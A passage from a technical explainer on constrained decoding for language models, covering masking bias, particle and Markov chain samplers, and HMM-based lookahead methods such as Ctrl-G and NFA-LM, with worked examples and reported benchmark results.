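Current systems often constrain only part of what the model writes. Anthropic applies the grammar only to Claude's final output, leaving its thinking unconstrained. XGrammar-2 can leave text unconstrained until the model writes a tag that opens a tool call, and then enforce that tool's schema. The guarantee then covers only what follows a tag, so the schema doesn't apply if the model describes the tool call in ordinary prose instead.

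Claude writes required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If "answer" is required and "explanation" is optional, the model has to answer before explaining. A developer can avoid this by making both fields required and listing the explanation first. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation, because a field that requests step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal.

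### Valid steps that never reach an end

A mask can also make a model repeat itself endlessly. OpenAI describes this problem for JSON mode, an older feature that enforces JSON syntax but no particular schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may produce blank space until it reaches the token limit. To help prevent this, the interface returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the conversation.

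Masking can lead to endless blank space because JSON allows any amount of it between elements. If a model is about to write ordinary prose, the mask removes the letters but keeps spaces and line breaks. A valid object remains possible after each blank, so the mask continues to allow more. With greedy decoding, the output never ends if a blank is always the most probable allowed token. With random sampling, a blank that has probability 0.9999 at every step would fill a limit of 4,000 tokens about two times in three.

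Strings and lists without a maximum length can also run on until the output hits the token limit, leaving the JSON object unclosed. A developer can set a maximum length where the provider supports one, and an engine can restrict whitespace in its grammar. A more general solution is to make the mask account for the number of tokens left, so the model still has room to close the object.

### Checks a user can run

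A program should check the stop reason before it reads the data. If the model refuses or reaches a token limit, the object may be missing or incomplete. Even a normal stop reason can be misleading if the developer has defined custom stop sequences, which are strings that end generation when they appear. In sample code for JSON mode, OpenAI notes that "stop" covers both a finished object and a custom stop sequence.

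The program should then validate the result against the original schema, since a software library may have sent the model a simplified one. Validators can skip keywords too. Python's jsonschema library doesn't check formats such as email addresses unless the developer turns that option on. When the output comes from Claude, the program should ignore capitalization when it compares a value with a fixed list.

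Before deployment, a developer can test the schema on objects known to be invalid. With an open engine, the developer can feed in {"guest": "Ana Ruiz", "nights": 0} token by token and confirm that the mask blocks it. The developer should also check that the engine accepts a valid booking, in case the mask is too strict. With a commercial interface, the developer can't see the mask but can ask the model for a booking of zero nights. If that booking comes back, the interface isn't enforcing the minimum. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have corrected the number on its own.

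## Correcting the sample with particles: approximate filtering and its failures

A program that generates several drafts of each output can correct much of the bias from masking. Sequential Monte Carlo does this by deciding which drafts to continue based on the product of each draft's A values, where A is the total base probability of the allowed tokens at a step.

The example of a text stuck at "mortg", under the rule that no word may exceed five letters, comes from Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They prompted a LLaMA model with "The Fed says". Another masked draft got stuck at "12 more meet".

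Their alternative keeps N partial drafts, called particles, which all start with weight 1. In the version that uses a mask, the program repeats three steps until every draft is finished:

1. Extend: it adds one token to each unfinished draft, drawn from the masked distribution.
2. Reweight: it multiplies each draft's weight by that step's A.
3. Resample: it draws N drafts from the current ones, with probability proportional to weight, and gives them all the same weight. Some drafts get several copies and others disappear.

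At the end, it returns one draft, again chosen in proportion to weight.

Suppose one draft has reached "mortg" and another "it will buy $100B in". After "mortg", the base model gives a very high probability to "age", which the rule forbids, so A might be 0.001. The other draft can continue with many short words, so its A might be 0.9. If their weights were equal before this step, each copy made in resampling is 900 times as likely to come from the second draft as from the first. One completion that Lew and colleagues obtained this way began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

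### Many particles and few

Under mild conditions, the distribution of the returned output approaches the conditional distribution as N grows, but it is only an approximation for any finite N. Lipkin and colleagues give a small example. A model writes two letters, and the second must be "a". The first letter is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. The second letter is "a" with probability 0.01 if the first was "a", and 0.99 if the first was "b". The valid outputs are therefore "aa", with probability 0.009, and "ba", with probability 0.099.

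| Method | Share of outputs that are "aa" |
|---|---|
| Masking | 90% |
| 10 particles | 39% |
| 100 particles | 9.2% |
| Exact conditioning | 8.3% |

The weights are correct, 0.01 for "aa" and 0.99 for "ba", but they only help if the program has drawn both. With ten particles, there is a 35% chance that all ten begin with "a", in which case the program can only return "aa". Every output is valid whatever the number of particles, so checking outputs against the rule wouldn't reveal the problem. Repeating the run doesn't help either, since a program that returns one output from each of a million ten-particle runs still returns "aa" 39% of the time.

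The average weight also estimates the constraint mass Z. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for any number of particles N, while the estimated distribution over outputs is biased for finite N. An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single run. Here Z is 0.108, but in the 35% of runs where every draft begins with "a", all ten weights are 0.01, so the estimate is also 0.01, and the equal weights might make it look reliable.

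Lew and colleagues point out that two versions of a particle sampler can be compared by the average logarithm of their estimates of Z. This average is never above log Z, and the gap is an upper bound on the sampler's KL divergence from the conditional distribution, so the version with the higher average has the smaller upper bound. Because Z is usually unknown, the comparison doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

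Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that without resampling, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the conditional distribution and the distribution that supplies the drafts. At 10 nats, that suggests tens of thousands of particles. Resampling during generation can reduce the number, but *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* warns that it may still be large when the drafts come from a mask. That paper uses automata to supply better drafts.

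Exact methods, such as rejection sampling and the more efficient version from Parys and colleagues, have a random running time. A particle sampler with a length limit does a bounded amount of work, but it is uncertain how closely its outputs follow the target distribution.

### When every particle fails

When a rule is too slow to check for every token in the vocabulary, the program can extend each draft with the unmasked base model, check only the token it drew, and set the draft's weight to zero if that token breaks the rule. As the number of drafts grows, this method converges to the same conditional distribution as masking, but every draft can get weight zero at the same step, leaving none to resample.

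Suppose 5% of unmasked extensions survive a certain step. A run with ten particles loses all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and a run with 100 loses all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If a text has ten such steps, a run with 100 particles fails about 6% of the time, and a run with ten almost always fails. Reducing the risk to one in a million per step takes 270 particles.

This seems to happen in practice. Lipkin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 400 complicated patterns and asked for a string matching each one. Ten unmasked particles produced a match 79.6% of the time. Any particle that passes the final check is a match, so probably none survived in about a fifth of cases. The base model alone matched 57% of the time, so if all the patterns were equally hard, ten failures in a row would be very rare. The failures must be concentrated on patterns that the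 model almost never matches.

Resampling divides each weight by the total, which is zero when every particle is dead, so the program needs a separate rule for this case. It has several options:

- It can report failure. This keeps the validity guarantee but gives up the completion guarantee.
- It can start the whole run again. The outputs remain valid, but the running time becomes random, as in rejection sampling, usually without rejection sampling's exactness.
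- It can go back one step and redraw until something survives. If all the drafts are copies of one text by then, this chooses the next token with the same probabilities as a mask, and so brings back the bias that the particles were meant to correct.
- It can return one of the dead drafts. The user then gets an invalid output, and unless the program adds a warning, nothing distinguishes it from a valid one.

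A mask keeps particles from dying only if it blocks every token that leads to a dead end. When Lipkin and colleagues had a model write JSON documents, their checker could detect some schema violations only once the document was complete. Even their best particle sampler, which never chose a token that the checker rejected, returned a conforming document only 90.3% of the time.

A check can also be too strict with partial drafts. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) state in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* that, to avoid this, a partial draft may get weight zero only if no continuation of it could be valid. A code checker might break this rule by rejecting a call to a function that the program hasn't defined yet, even though the definition could come later in the file. The sampler would then never produce a program written in that order. Adding particles wouldn't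 help, and checking the outputs for validity wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be valid.

### Many copies of one draft

Resampling can produce many outputs with very little variety, because copies of a particle share everything generated before they were copied. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss in models that fill in blanked-out text block by block. They weight particles by the model's confidence or by a scoring model and impose no hard constraint, but the resampling step is the same.

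Even when 16 particles have equal weights, one round of ordinary resampling loses about 36% of them on average, because each particle misses all 16 draws with probability (15/16)¹⁶. These losses build up over a run. On grade-school math problems, the 16 final outputs descended from an average of 5.2 initial drafts with the model LLaDA-1.5 and only 1.06 with Dream-7B.

The usual diagnostic doesn't detect this. The effective sample size is

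(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Many programs resample only when it falls below a threshold, such as N/2. Ordinary resampling makes the weights equal, which returns the effective sample size to N even if all N drafts are copies of the same draft. As Tuccio and colleagues point out, choosing the highest-weight particle at that point is arbitrary, because all the weights are equal.

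A user can easily mistake agreement among copied drafts for confidence. Suppose half of all answers under the conditional distribution begin with "yes" and half with "no", and the program resamples ten equally weighted drafts after every token. By chance, one answer gets more copies than the other, and eventually the other disappears. Biologists call the same process in small populations genetic drift. With ten particles, it takes fewer than 20 tokens on average for every draft to descend from a single ancestor, and all ten answers then begin with the same word. Over many runs, "yes" and "no" appear with the right frequencies, but each run ends in unanimous answers even though the model is evenly divided. Several independent runs would reveal the disagreement.

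Lew and colleagues reduce duplication by extending each draft in several ways and then selecting N different ones, with weights adjusted to avoid bias. The selected drafts can still share a long beginning. Ahmadi and colleagues let the weights stay unequal after resampling, so more low-weight drafts survive. They also raise any weight that has fallen below 1/N of the largest. With Dream-7B on the math problems, the average number of surviving initial drafts rose from 1.06 to 4.36, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16 rose from 78.5% to 89.9%.

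Raising the low weights changes the distribution the sampler approximates, although Ahmadi and colleagues bound the change. With a hard constraint, a program would also have to leave weights of exactly zero unchanged, or it would give invalid drafts a positive weight.

### Adding checks that a mask can't perform

Loula and colleagues divide the rule into two parts. A mask enforces the part that is quick to check, usually a grammar. The program applies the slower checks only to its current drafts and multiplies the results into their weights. For database queries, the mask enforces SQL syntax, and a slower check confirms that each column belongs to the table in question. For Python, the program runs the unfinished code on a test case and discards drafts that cause an error. It resamples after each line of code because a half-written line can't run.

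They tested this with ten particles on four tasks, using Llama models with 70 billion parameters for Python and 8 billion for the other tasks. The Python task used no grammar. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for molecules, where they are average drug-likeness ratings out of 100.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
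| Mask | 8.6 | 18.9 | – | 55.9 |
| Mask and weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | – | 59.7 |
| Mask, weights and slow checks | 25.7 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 61.8 |
| The same with resampling | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

The second and third rows use the same rule, so the difference between them shows the effect of correcting the mask's bias. On database queries, the correction added 3.8 points, similar to the five-point gap that Parys and colleagues found between masking and rejection sampling. It also helped with molecules but not with planning goals. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may cause less bias in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

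Much of the remaining improvement comes from the slow checks, which give the program new information. The check for planning goals, for example, simulates a plan known to be correct and tests whether the result fits the goal the model has written so far. This makes the goals more accurate but changes the rule, so the higher scores don't measure how faithfully the program samples.

Resampling clearly helped on every task except database queries. On three tasks, the full method matched or beat a version without resampling that used ten times as many particles. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

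Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to its target distribution, using one representative problem per task. Weighting brought the outputs closer on all four problems, and resampling brought them closer still on the Python and planning problems. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses their software, GenLM Control, to enforce pass/fail rules on small models.

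### Estimating the weight from a few tokens

Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, produces masked drafts and usable weights without checking the whole vocabulary. It draws a token from the base model and checks it against the rule. If the token breaks the rule, the method removes it from the vocabulary and draws again from the rest, until it finds an allowed token. Each allowed token is as likely to be chosen as it would be under a full mask.

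The program still needs A to update the draft's weight, but it hasn't checked enough tokens to calculate it. It therefore searches a second time, with the rejected tokens still removed, until it finds another allowed token, which may be x again. Only x goes into the draft. If the first search rejected tokens with a total probability of ψ, and the two searches together rejected n tokens, the estimate is

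Â = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Suppose there is one allowed token, with probability 0.2, and one forbidden token, with probability 0.8. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both searches find the allowed token at once | 0.04 | 1 |
| Only the second search hits the forbidden token | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| The first search hits the forbidden token | 0.80 | 0.1 |

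The average is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, which is exactly A. A simpler estimate from ordinary rejection sampling, one divided by the number of draws in a single search, would average 0.40 here.

To see why Â is unbiased in general, call the rejected tokens r₁ to rₙ, in order, and let Sᵢ be the total probability of the first i. Suppose the program accepts x after k rejections and ends the second search with the allowed token x*. The probability of this sequence of events is

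[product over i of p(rᵢ)/(1 − Sᵢ₋₁)] × p(x)/(1 − Sₖ) × p(x*)/(1 − Sₙ)

The estimate is (1 − Sₖ)/(n + 1), so multiplying it by the probability of the run cancels 1 − Sₖ. The program could have accepted x after any number of rejections from 0 to n. These n + 1 cases contribute equally, so adding them cancels the divisor n + 1. This leaves p(x) times the probability that a single search rejects r₁ to rₙ and then accepts x*. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all possible searches, so the total is p(x). Adding p(x) over every allowed token gives A.

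The estimate for each step therefore equals A on average, whichever token the program picks. Because the estimates at different steps use separate random draws, their product equals, on average, the product of the A values, which is the weight the draft should have. The estimates add noise to the weights, but the convergence guarantee still holds.

The number of checks depends on A and on how the base model spreads its probability over forbidden tokens. A forbidden token with probability p comes up before any allowed token with probability π = p/(p + A). The expected number of checks for both searches is

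2 + (sum over forbidden tokens of 2π − π²)

Suppose A is 0.01, one forbidden token has probability 0.98, and 100,000 other forbidden tokens share the remaining 0.01. The program needs about 5 checks on average. Rejection sampling that didn't remove tokens would need 200 checks to find two allowed tokens, and a full mask would need more than 100,000. If 1,000 forbidden tokens shared the 0.99 equally instead, removing them one at a time would help much less, and the program would need about 174 checks. In the pattern-matching test, the program typically needed two or three.

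Lipkin and colleagues compared five methods on five tasks. Each cell gives the score out of 100 and the seconds per example. Scores for molecules again measure drug-likeness.

| Task | Base model | One draft, same distribution as a mask | Ten full drafts, then check | Ten unmasked particles | Five particles with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 / 0.8 | 56.9 / 1.1 | 60.0 / 2.8 | 59.6 / 2.9 | 60.8 / 5.3 |
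| JSON | 68.3 / 2.4 | 78.1 / 3.8 | 84.5 / 6.2 | 86.6 / 6.3 | 90.3 / 10.5 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 / 1.1 | 18.0 / 0.8 | 20.5 / 4.6 | 47.9 / 3.2 | 52.8 / 2.6 |
| Molecules | 15.0 / 0.5 | 56.8 / 0.6 | 53.9 / 2.0 | 54.9 / 2.0 | 56.8 / 1.5 |
| Pattern matching | 57.0 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.1 | 78.1 / 0.3 | 79.6 / 0.2 | 99.0 / 0.4 |

On pattern matching, the only task where running a full mask was practical, the full mask took 6.9 seconds per string, while the single draft took 0.13 seconds and was about as accurate.

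The evidence for particles is more mixed. They clearly beat a single draft on JSON and planning goals, and by a smaller margin on database queries. They made no difference on molecules and pattern matching, where the checkers never allow a dead end and a single draft was therefore already reliable. On database queries, generating ten full drafts and then checking them scored within a point of the new method and took about half the time. With the particle counts in the table, the new method was slower than unmasked particles on three of the five tasks. Lipkin and colleagues also varied the number of particles, and they report that the new method reached higher accuracy in less time on every task.

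These scores measure how useful the answers are. They don't show how close the outputs came to the conditional distribution.

### Moving between valid outputs

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from one complete valid output and change it repeatedly, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program generates the first draft under a mask. At each step, it cuts the current draft at a random point, regenerates the rest under the mask, and decides whether to accept the new version. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

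[P(new) × q(old | new)] / [P(old) × q(new | old)]

P is the base model's probability, and q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The conditional distribution divides both values of P by Z, which cancels, so the program never needs to compute Z.

The simplest version writes each new draft from scratch. The ratio is then the product of the new draft's A values divided by the product of the old draft's. In the two-letter example, the program always accepts a change from "aa" to "ba", since the ratio is 0.99/0.01. It accepts the reverse change only about 1% of the time.

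If each masked draft finishes, the program has a valid output after every step, so it can stop at any time. Unlike a particle sampler, it can't run out of drafts. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also prove that the total variation distance from the conditional distribution never increases between steps, as long as the program sometimes discards the whole draft. The distance reaches zero only in the limit, and the proof doesn't give a rate of convergence. In the two-letter example, the program outputs "aa" 90% of the time at the start, 34% after ten steps and 11% after 30, compared with the correct 8.3%. If the program stops too early, its output is still valid, and nothing indicates that it needed more steps.

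The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for program synthesis and sentence parsing. After ten steps, the version that starts again each time reduced the measured divergence by an average factor of 5.1 compared with masking. The factor was 2.1 for cutting at a uniformly random point and 2.4 for cutting more often where the model was uncertain. These divergences were measured from the base model, and they differ from divergences from the conditional distribution by a constant. The factors therefore show which sampler came closer to the conditional distribution, but they aren't ratios of the samplers' divergences from it.

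They also generated test inputs for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. They ran the fuzzer for an hour from 100 inputs per method and measured the share of the program's branches it reached. On the SQLite database engine, it reached 28.3% of branches with inputs from masking and 33.7% with inputs from the best version of the new method. On an XML parser, it reached 10.7% and 12.8%.

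The comparison used the same number of inputs for each method, but the amount of computation differed. Ten steps can require eleven drafts per input, or 1,100 drafts for all 100 inputs, while masking needed 100. Rejection sampling would have needed more than 10,000.

Of the three versions, starting again each time gave the lowest divergence from the conditional distribution but reached only 32.4% of SQLite's branches. Cutting where the model was uncertain reached the most branches, perhaps because it explores variants of the same input, as Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest.

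## Looking ahead with an automaton and a simpler model

Future validity is intractable for language models in general, but a program can compute it quickly if the model is a Markov chain and the rule is a finite automaton. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference in a method called GeLaTo. It multiplies the language model's probability for each next token by a future validity computed from a much simpler model, trained to imitate the language model.

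### Hidden Markov models

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each position, it draws a hidden state with probabilities that depend only on the previous hidden state, then draws a word with probabilities that depend only on the current one. The hidden states never appear in the text and have no preset meaning. Training shapes them to help predict words.

For example, suppose an HMM has two hidden states, "outdoors" and "indoors", and stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The next word is "snow" with probability 0.2 outdoors and 0.01 indoors. The text must contain "snow", which has not yet appeared. If one word remains, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.181 from outdoors and 0.029 from indoors. If two words remain, one more step of the backward pass gives 0.314 and 0.069.

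Suppose the language model is choosing the word before those two, and gives "mountain" a probability of 0.4 and "kitchen" 0.6. According to the HMM, the text is outdoors with probability 0.95 after "mountain" and 0.05 after "kitchen". The estimated future validities are therefore 0.302 for "mountain" and 0.082 for "kitchen". Multiplying each word's probability by its estimated validity and rescaling raises "mountain" to 0.71. A mask would leave it at 0.4, because "snow" can still follow either word.

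Training the HMM doesn't involve the rule, so the same HMM works with any rule for which a program can compute the backward pass. Zhang and colleagues sampled about 8 million texts of 32 tokens from GPT-2 Large and fitted an HMM with 4,096 hidden states to them. This approximately minimizes the KL divergence of the language model from the HMM.

### From keywords to any finite automaton

GeLaTo handled only rules requiring certain keywords to appear, and the computation it needed doubled with each extra keyword. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CommonGen, a benchmark that gives a model three to five concepts, such as "car", "snow" and "drive", and asks for a natural sentence that uses them all. They also compared copies of the HMM from different stages of training and found that those that imitated GPT-2 better led to sentences closer to those written by people.

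In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) extended the method to any rule that a deterministic automaton can check. Their system, Ctrl-G, computes a table with an entry for every position, hidden state and automaton state. For a text of n tokens, an automaton with m transitions and an HMM with h hidden states, computing the table takes time proportional to n × m × h².

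In one example, the sentence must end with "in the park". The masking engine Guidance produced an unrelated fragment with the phrase added at the end, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Ctrl-G also continued stories or filled gaps in them, under rules about length and required phrases. The language model, TULU2-7B, received only the text before a gap. The text after the gap was part of the rule, so the HMM had to steer the model towards a filling that fitted it. Although its structure was simple, this HMM had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters.

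Ctrl-G always obeyed these rules when filling gaps, while GPT-4 obeyed them 36% of the time. People also rated the quality of Ctrl-G's fillings slightly higher. For continuations, GPT-4 obeyed the rules 57% of the time, but people rated its text higher than Ctrl-G's. Each system wrote 128 drafts per task and returned the one with the highest probability. A program that discarded GPT-4's invalid drafts before choosing would probably have narrowed the gap in validity considerably.

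### Letting the language model read the past

An HMM predicts well only if its hidden state retains what matters in the text so far. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that in an HMM with H hidden states, the text so far can carry at most log₂ H bits of information about the rest. That is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 for 32,768.

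In practice, HMMs can fail to use even obvious context. Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave one the words "they fired the coach after just one", then replaced "coach" with "employee". Its predictions for the next word barely changed, although "season" and "game" are much more natural in the sentence about the coach.

LTLA uses the language model to estimate the HMM's current hidden state. A small added layer converts the model's internal representation of the text into a probability for each hidden state, and the HMM still predicts what follows. Because the rest of the HMM is the same for every text, the program can still compute the table once and reuse it. LTLA predicted continuations better than a plain HMM, especially the first few words, and added 14% to generation time in a test on avoiding toxic language.

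These are the CommonGen results for the three HMM methods and three earlier ones, all using GPT-2 Large. BLEU measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | How it looks ahead | Sentences with all concepts | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Trained classifier | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| NADO (development set) | Trained neural model | 88.8% | 30.8 |
| A*esque | Search with a heuristic | 98.8% | 28.2 |
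| GeLaTo | HMM | 100% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | Larger HMM | 100% | 31.5 |
| LTLA | HMM with a neural layer | 100% | 32.1 |

Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare LTLA with the plain HMM from GeLaTo and find a gain of 3.1 BLEU points. The gain over Ctrl-G's larger HMM is only 0.6. GeLaTo and LTLA both used beam search in this test, so their scores reflect the best sentences the search found and don't show whether sampling would produce valid sentences at the right frequencies.

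### Why validity survives a bad imitation

At the last position there are no future tokens to estimate, so the final token gets a factor of 1 if the automaton accepts the finished text and 0 if it rejects it. This prevents an invalid text from being completed, however poor the earlier estimates were. Sun and Meel prove this for their HMM method, provided at least one token has positive weight at every step.

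That condition fails if the HMM gives zero probability to a word that every valid ending requires, or if a program estimates future validity by sampling and gets zero for every token. No token then has any weight, so the program must stop without an output or choose a token some other way. If it uses the language model's unmasked probabilities, it may return an invalid text without reporting an error.

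Closeness to the conditional distribution is not similarly guaranteed, because it depends on how well the HMM approximates the language model's continuations. Sun and Meel acknowledge that their theory does not bound this error. An HMM that does not distinguish a coach from an employee can favor the wrong tokens for the same reason that Pachet's table did when it recorded only the last symbol.

### Finishing within the token limit

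An ordinary mask doesn't account for the length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* introduces a stricter mask, called globally constrained decoding, which allows a token only if a valid text can still end within the limit.

The program finds these tokens with a backward pass that records only yes or no for each state at each position. At the length limit, it marks the automaton's accepting states. At each earlier position, it marks every state from which some token leads to a state marked at the next position. An end marker that can repeat fills the unused positions in shorter texts. During generation, the program keeps a token only if it leads to a marked state.

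Suppose the output must have the form {"x": 123}, with any whole number allowed, and there is room for one more token. An ordinary mask would accept another digit, since a brace could follow it later. The stricter mask accepts only the closing brace. This guarantees a complete, valid output for any rule that has a valid text within the limit, but the number may be wrong because a model that was about to write 12345 might be cut off at 123.

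The stricter mask still doesn't account for how likely each valid ending is, so it has the same kind of bias as ordinary masking. A probabilistic version adds a hidden Markov model (HMM) and uses the combined model to propose tokens for a particle method. The particle weights correct for errors in the HMM as the number of particles grows.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 requests that required calls to software functions, with a limit of 128 tokens. With an ordinary mask and 16 particles, 95.4% of the JSON outputs were valid, compared with 100% for both new versions. The share of correct calls was 69.7% with the ordinary mask and 71.6% with the largest HMM. With only four particles, that HMM still reached 70.5%.

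Needing fewer particles doesn't necessarily save time. Compared with unconstrained generation, the ordinary mask took 1.08 times as long per token, the stricter mask 1.10 times, and the HMM versions between 3.1 and 10.2 times. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, four particles with the largest HMM would take more than twice as long as 16 with the ordinary mask.

On CommonGen, with GPT-2 Large and a limit of 32 tokens, the HMM version had higher BLEU scores than the ordinary mask with the same number of particles. In this test, the particle weights also included the HMM's estimate of future validity, so resampling could favor drafts likely to fit in all the keywords later.

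The third test asked for database queries in SQL. The scores are the percentage of 500 queries that returned the right answer:

| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Stricter mask | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Stricter mask with HMM | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With eight particles, the HMM added almost nothing to the stricter mask, and both beat the ordinary mask by only nine or ten queries. The single-particle column is more informative about the HMM itself, because resampling has no other particles to choose from and can't correct the HMM's mistakes. There the HMM lowered accuracy by 3.6 points compared with the ordinary mask.

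### The price of a deterministic automaton

Ctrl-G requires a deterministic automaton (DFA), which can be very large even for a simple rule. For example, if the k-th token from the end must be a keyword, a nondeterministic automaton (NFA) needs only about k states. Whenever the NFA reads a keyword, it can follow two branches. One skips the keyword, and the other treats it as the k-th token from the end and starts counting. The NFA accepts the text if at least one branch has the right position.

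Unlike an NFA, a DFA can't branch on where the text might end, so its states must record which of the last k tokens were keywords. There are 2^k possible patterns, and each needs its own state. For k = 20, that means about a million states, compared with about 21 for the NFA. With a limit of 64 tokens and an HMM of only 128 hidden states, Ctrl-G's table would have 8.6 billion entries.

Practical rules can have the same problem. The paper on globally constrained decoding gives the example of a function that takes paired inputs (x1 and y1, x2 and y2, and so on) and requires at least one complete pair. Each additional pair adds a fixed number of states to the NFA but multiplies the size of the DFA. For the SQL grammar in the test above, an NFA that read whole tokens had 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the equivalent DFA.

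With an NFA, a backward pass can count the same text more than once. The probabilistic version of globally constrained decoding does this, and relies on the particle weights to correct the error. Without enough particles, texts with many accepting paths appear too often.

### Estimating the count by sampling

Sun and Meel avoid the double counting with their method, NFA-LM. It relies on the fact that checking whether an NFA accepts a given ending is quick, even though counting all the endings it accepts is hard.

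Suppose an NFA can move from its current state to B or C. It accepts 60 endings from B and 50 from C, including 20 that it accepts from both. Adding 60 and 50 gives 110, but there are only 90 different endings. A program can keep each ending with probability one in ten, which leaves about six from B and five from C. It then discards any of the five from C that the NFA also accepts from B, which will be about two. About nine endings remain, and multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of about 90.

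NFA-LM does this backwards from the last position, for every combination of automaton state and hidden state:

1. It takes the stored endings of the states that can come next and adds a token to the front of each.
2. It randomly discards some of them, so that the chance of keeping an ending is proportional to the ending's probability under the HMM.
3. If several next states accept the same ending, it counts only the copy from the first of them in a fixed order.
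4. It estimates the total probability of the valid endings from the number that remain. To limit the effect of unlucky samples, it repeats the process and takes medians.

During generation, the program finds every state the NFA could be in after the text so far, merges these states' stored endings in the same way, and uses the result to estimate future validity for each candidate token.

The running time is at most proportional to n² × m³ × h² / ε², ignoring vocabulary size and some logarithmic factors, where n is the length, m the number of NFA states, h the number of hidden states and ε the permitted relative error in each estimate. Doubling the number of NFA states multiplies this limit by about eight, whereas the size of an equivalent DFA can double with each state added to the NFA.

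The method doesn't extend to context-free grammars in practice. An approximate counting algorithm for them exists, but Sun and Meel note that its best known running time grows with the 57th power of the length.

### A test on 500 difficult rules

Sun and Meel tested NFA-LM on 500 CommonGen tasks with rules chosen to be hard for DFAs. For example, some rules required a keyword to appear an odd number of times or on both sides of a separator. Each output could have up to 64 tokens, and each method had 256 seconds per task. Gemma-4-E2B, a small open-weight model from Google, wrote all the outputs except those in the first row. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, graded the quality of valid outputs from 1 to 4.

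| Method | Valid outputs | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rule in the prompt | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma, rule in the prompt | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

One rule required a keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and". With XGrammar, which applies a mask, the model wrote "The actress uses an iron to curl her hair for a dramatic effect." The sentence was complete but didn't yet satisfy the rule, so the mask blocked the end marker. The model then repeated the word "end" dozens of times and finished with "and uses" as it approached the length limit. NFA-LM began the sentence the same way but continued with "for her role and uses the style in the film". XGrammar's output received a grade of 1.5, and NFA-LM's received 3.0.

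XGrammar and NFA-LM both completed every task, so their average grades cover the same 500 rules, and the difference of 0.64 is good evidence that looking ahead helps. However, the prompt for both methods left out the rule, and XGrammar might have done better if the prompt had included it.

The grades for Ctrl-G cover only the tasks it completed, which were mostly those with smaller automata. Its higher average is more likely due to easier tasks than to its exact calculation of the HMM's probabilities, which is Sun and Meel's explanation. The errors they measured in NFA-LM's estimates were well below 1%, which seems too small to explain a difference of 0.23.

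The comparison also leaves out rejection sampling. Gemma took one second per attempt and followed the rule 45.4% of the time when the prompt stated it. In the 28.5 seconds that NFA-LM took, a program could have made 28 attempts and returned the first valid one. That would probably have solved many of the tasks, but not those where the model almost never follows the rule.

### A bound of 6.4 and a measured error of 0.003

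Sun and Meel prove that, with high probability, the total variation distance between NFA-LM's outputs and those of an exact HMM-guided sampler is at most n × ε. Their test used n = 64 and ε = 0.1, which gives a bound of 6.4. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so at these settings the theorem doesn't show whether the outputs were close to the target distribution or far from it.

To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, ε would have to be 64 times smaller. The running time grows with 1/ε², so if all of it grew at that rate, each output would take about 4,100 times as long, or 32 hours instead of 28.5 seconds.

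The theorem may also not cover the program they timed. At these settings, their formulas require around 400 million small sets of samples for each combination of position, automaton state and hidden state, and every rule has thousands of such combinations. That wouldn't fit on the 48-gigabyte graphics processor they used, so the program presumably took fewer samples or used a shortcut.

The measured errors are much more encouraging. When Sun and Meel compared NFA-LM's estimates of future validity with exact values for the HMM at every position of an output, the largest relative error was 0.00315. If errors were no larger for every possible beginning of a text, the proof's argument would limit the total variation distance to about 0.2.

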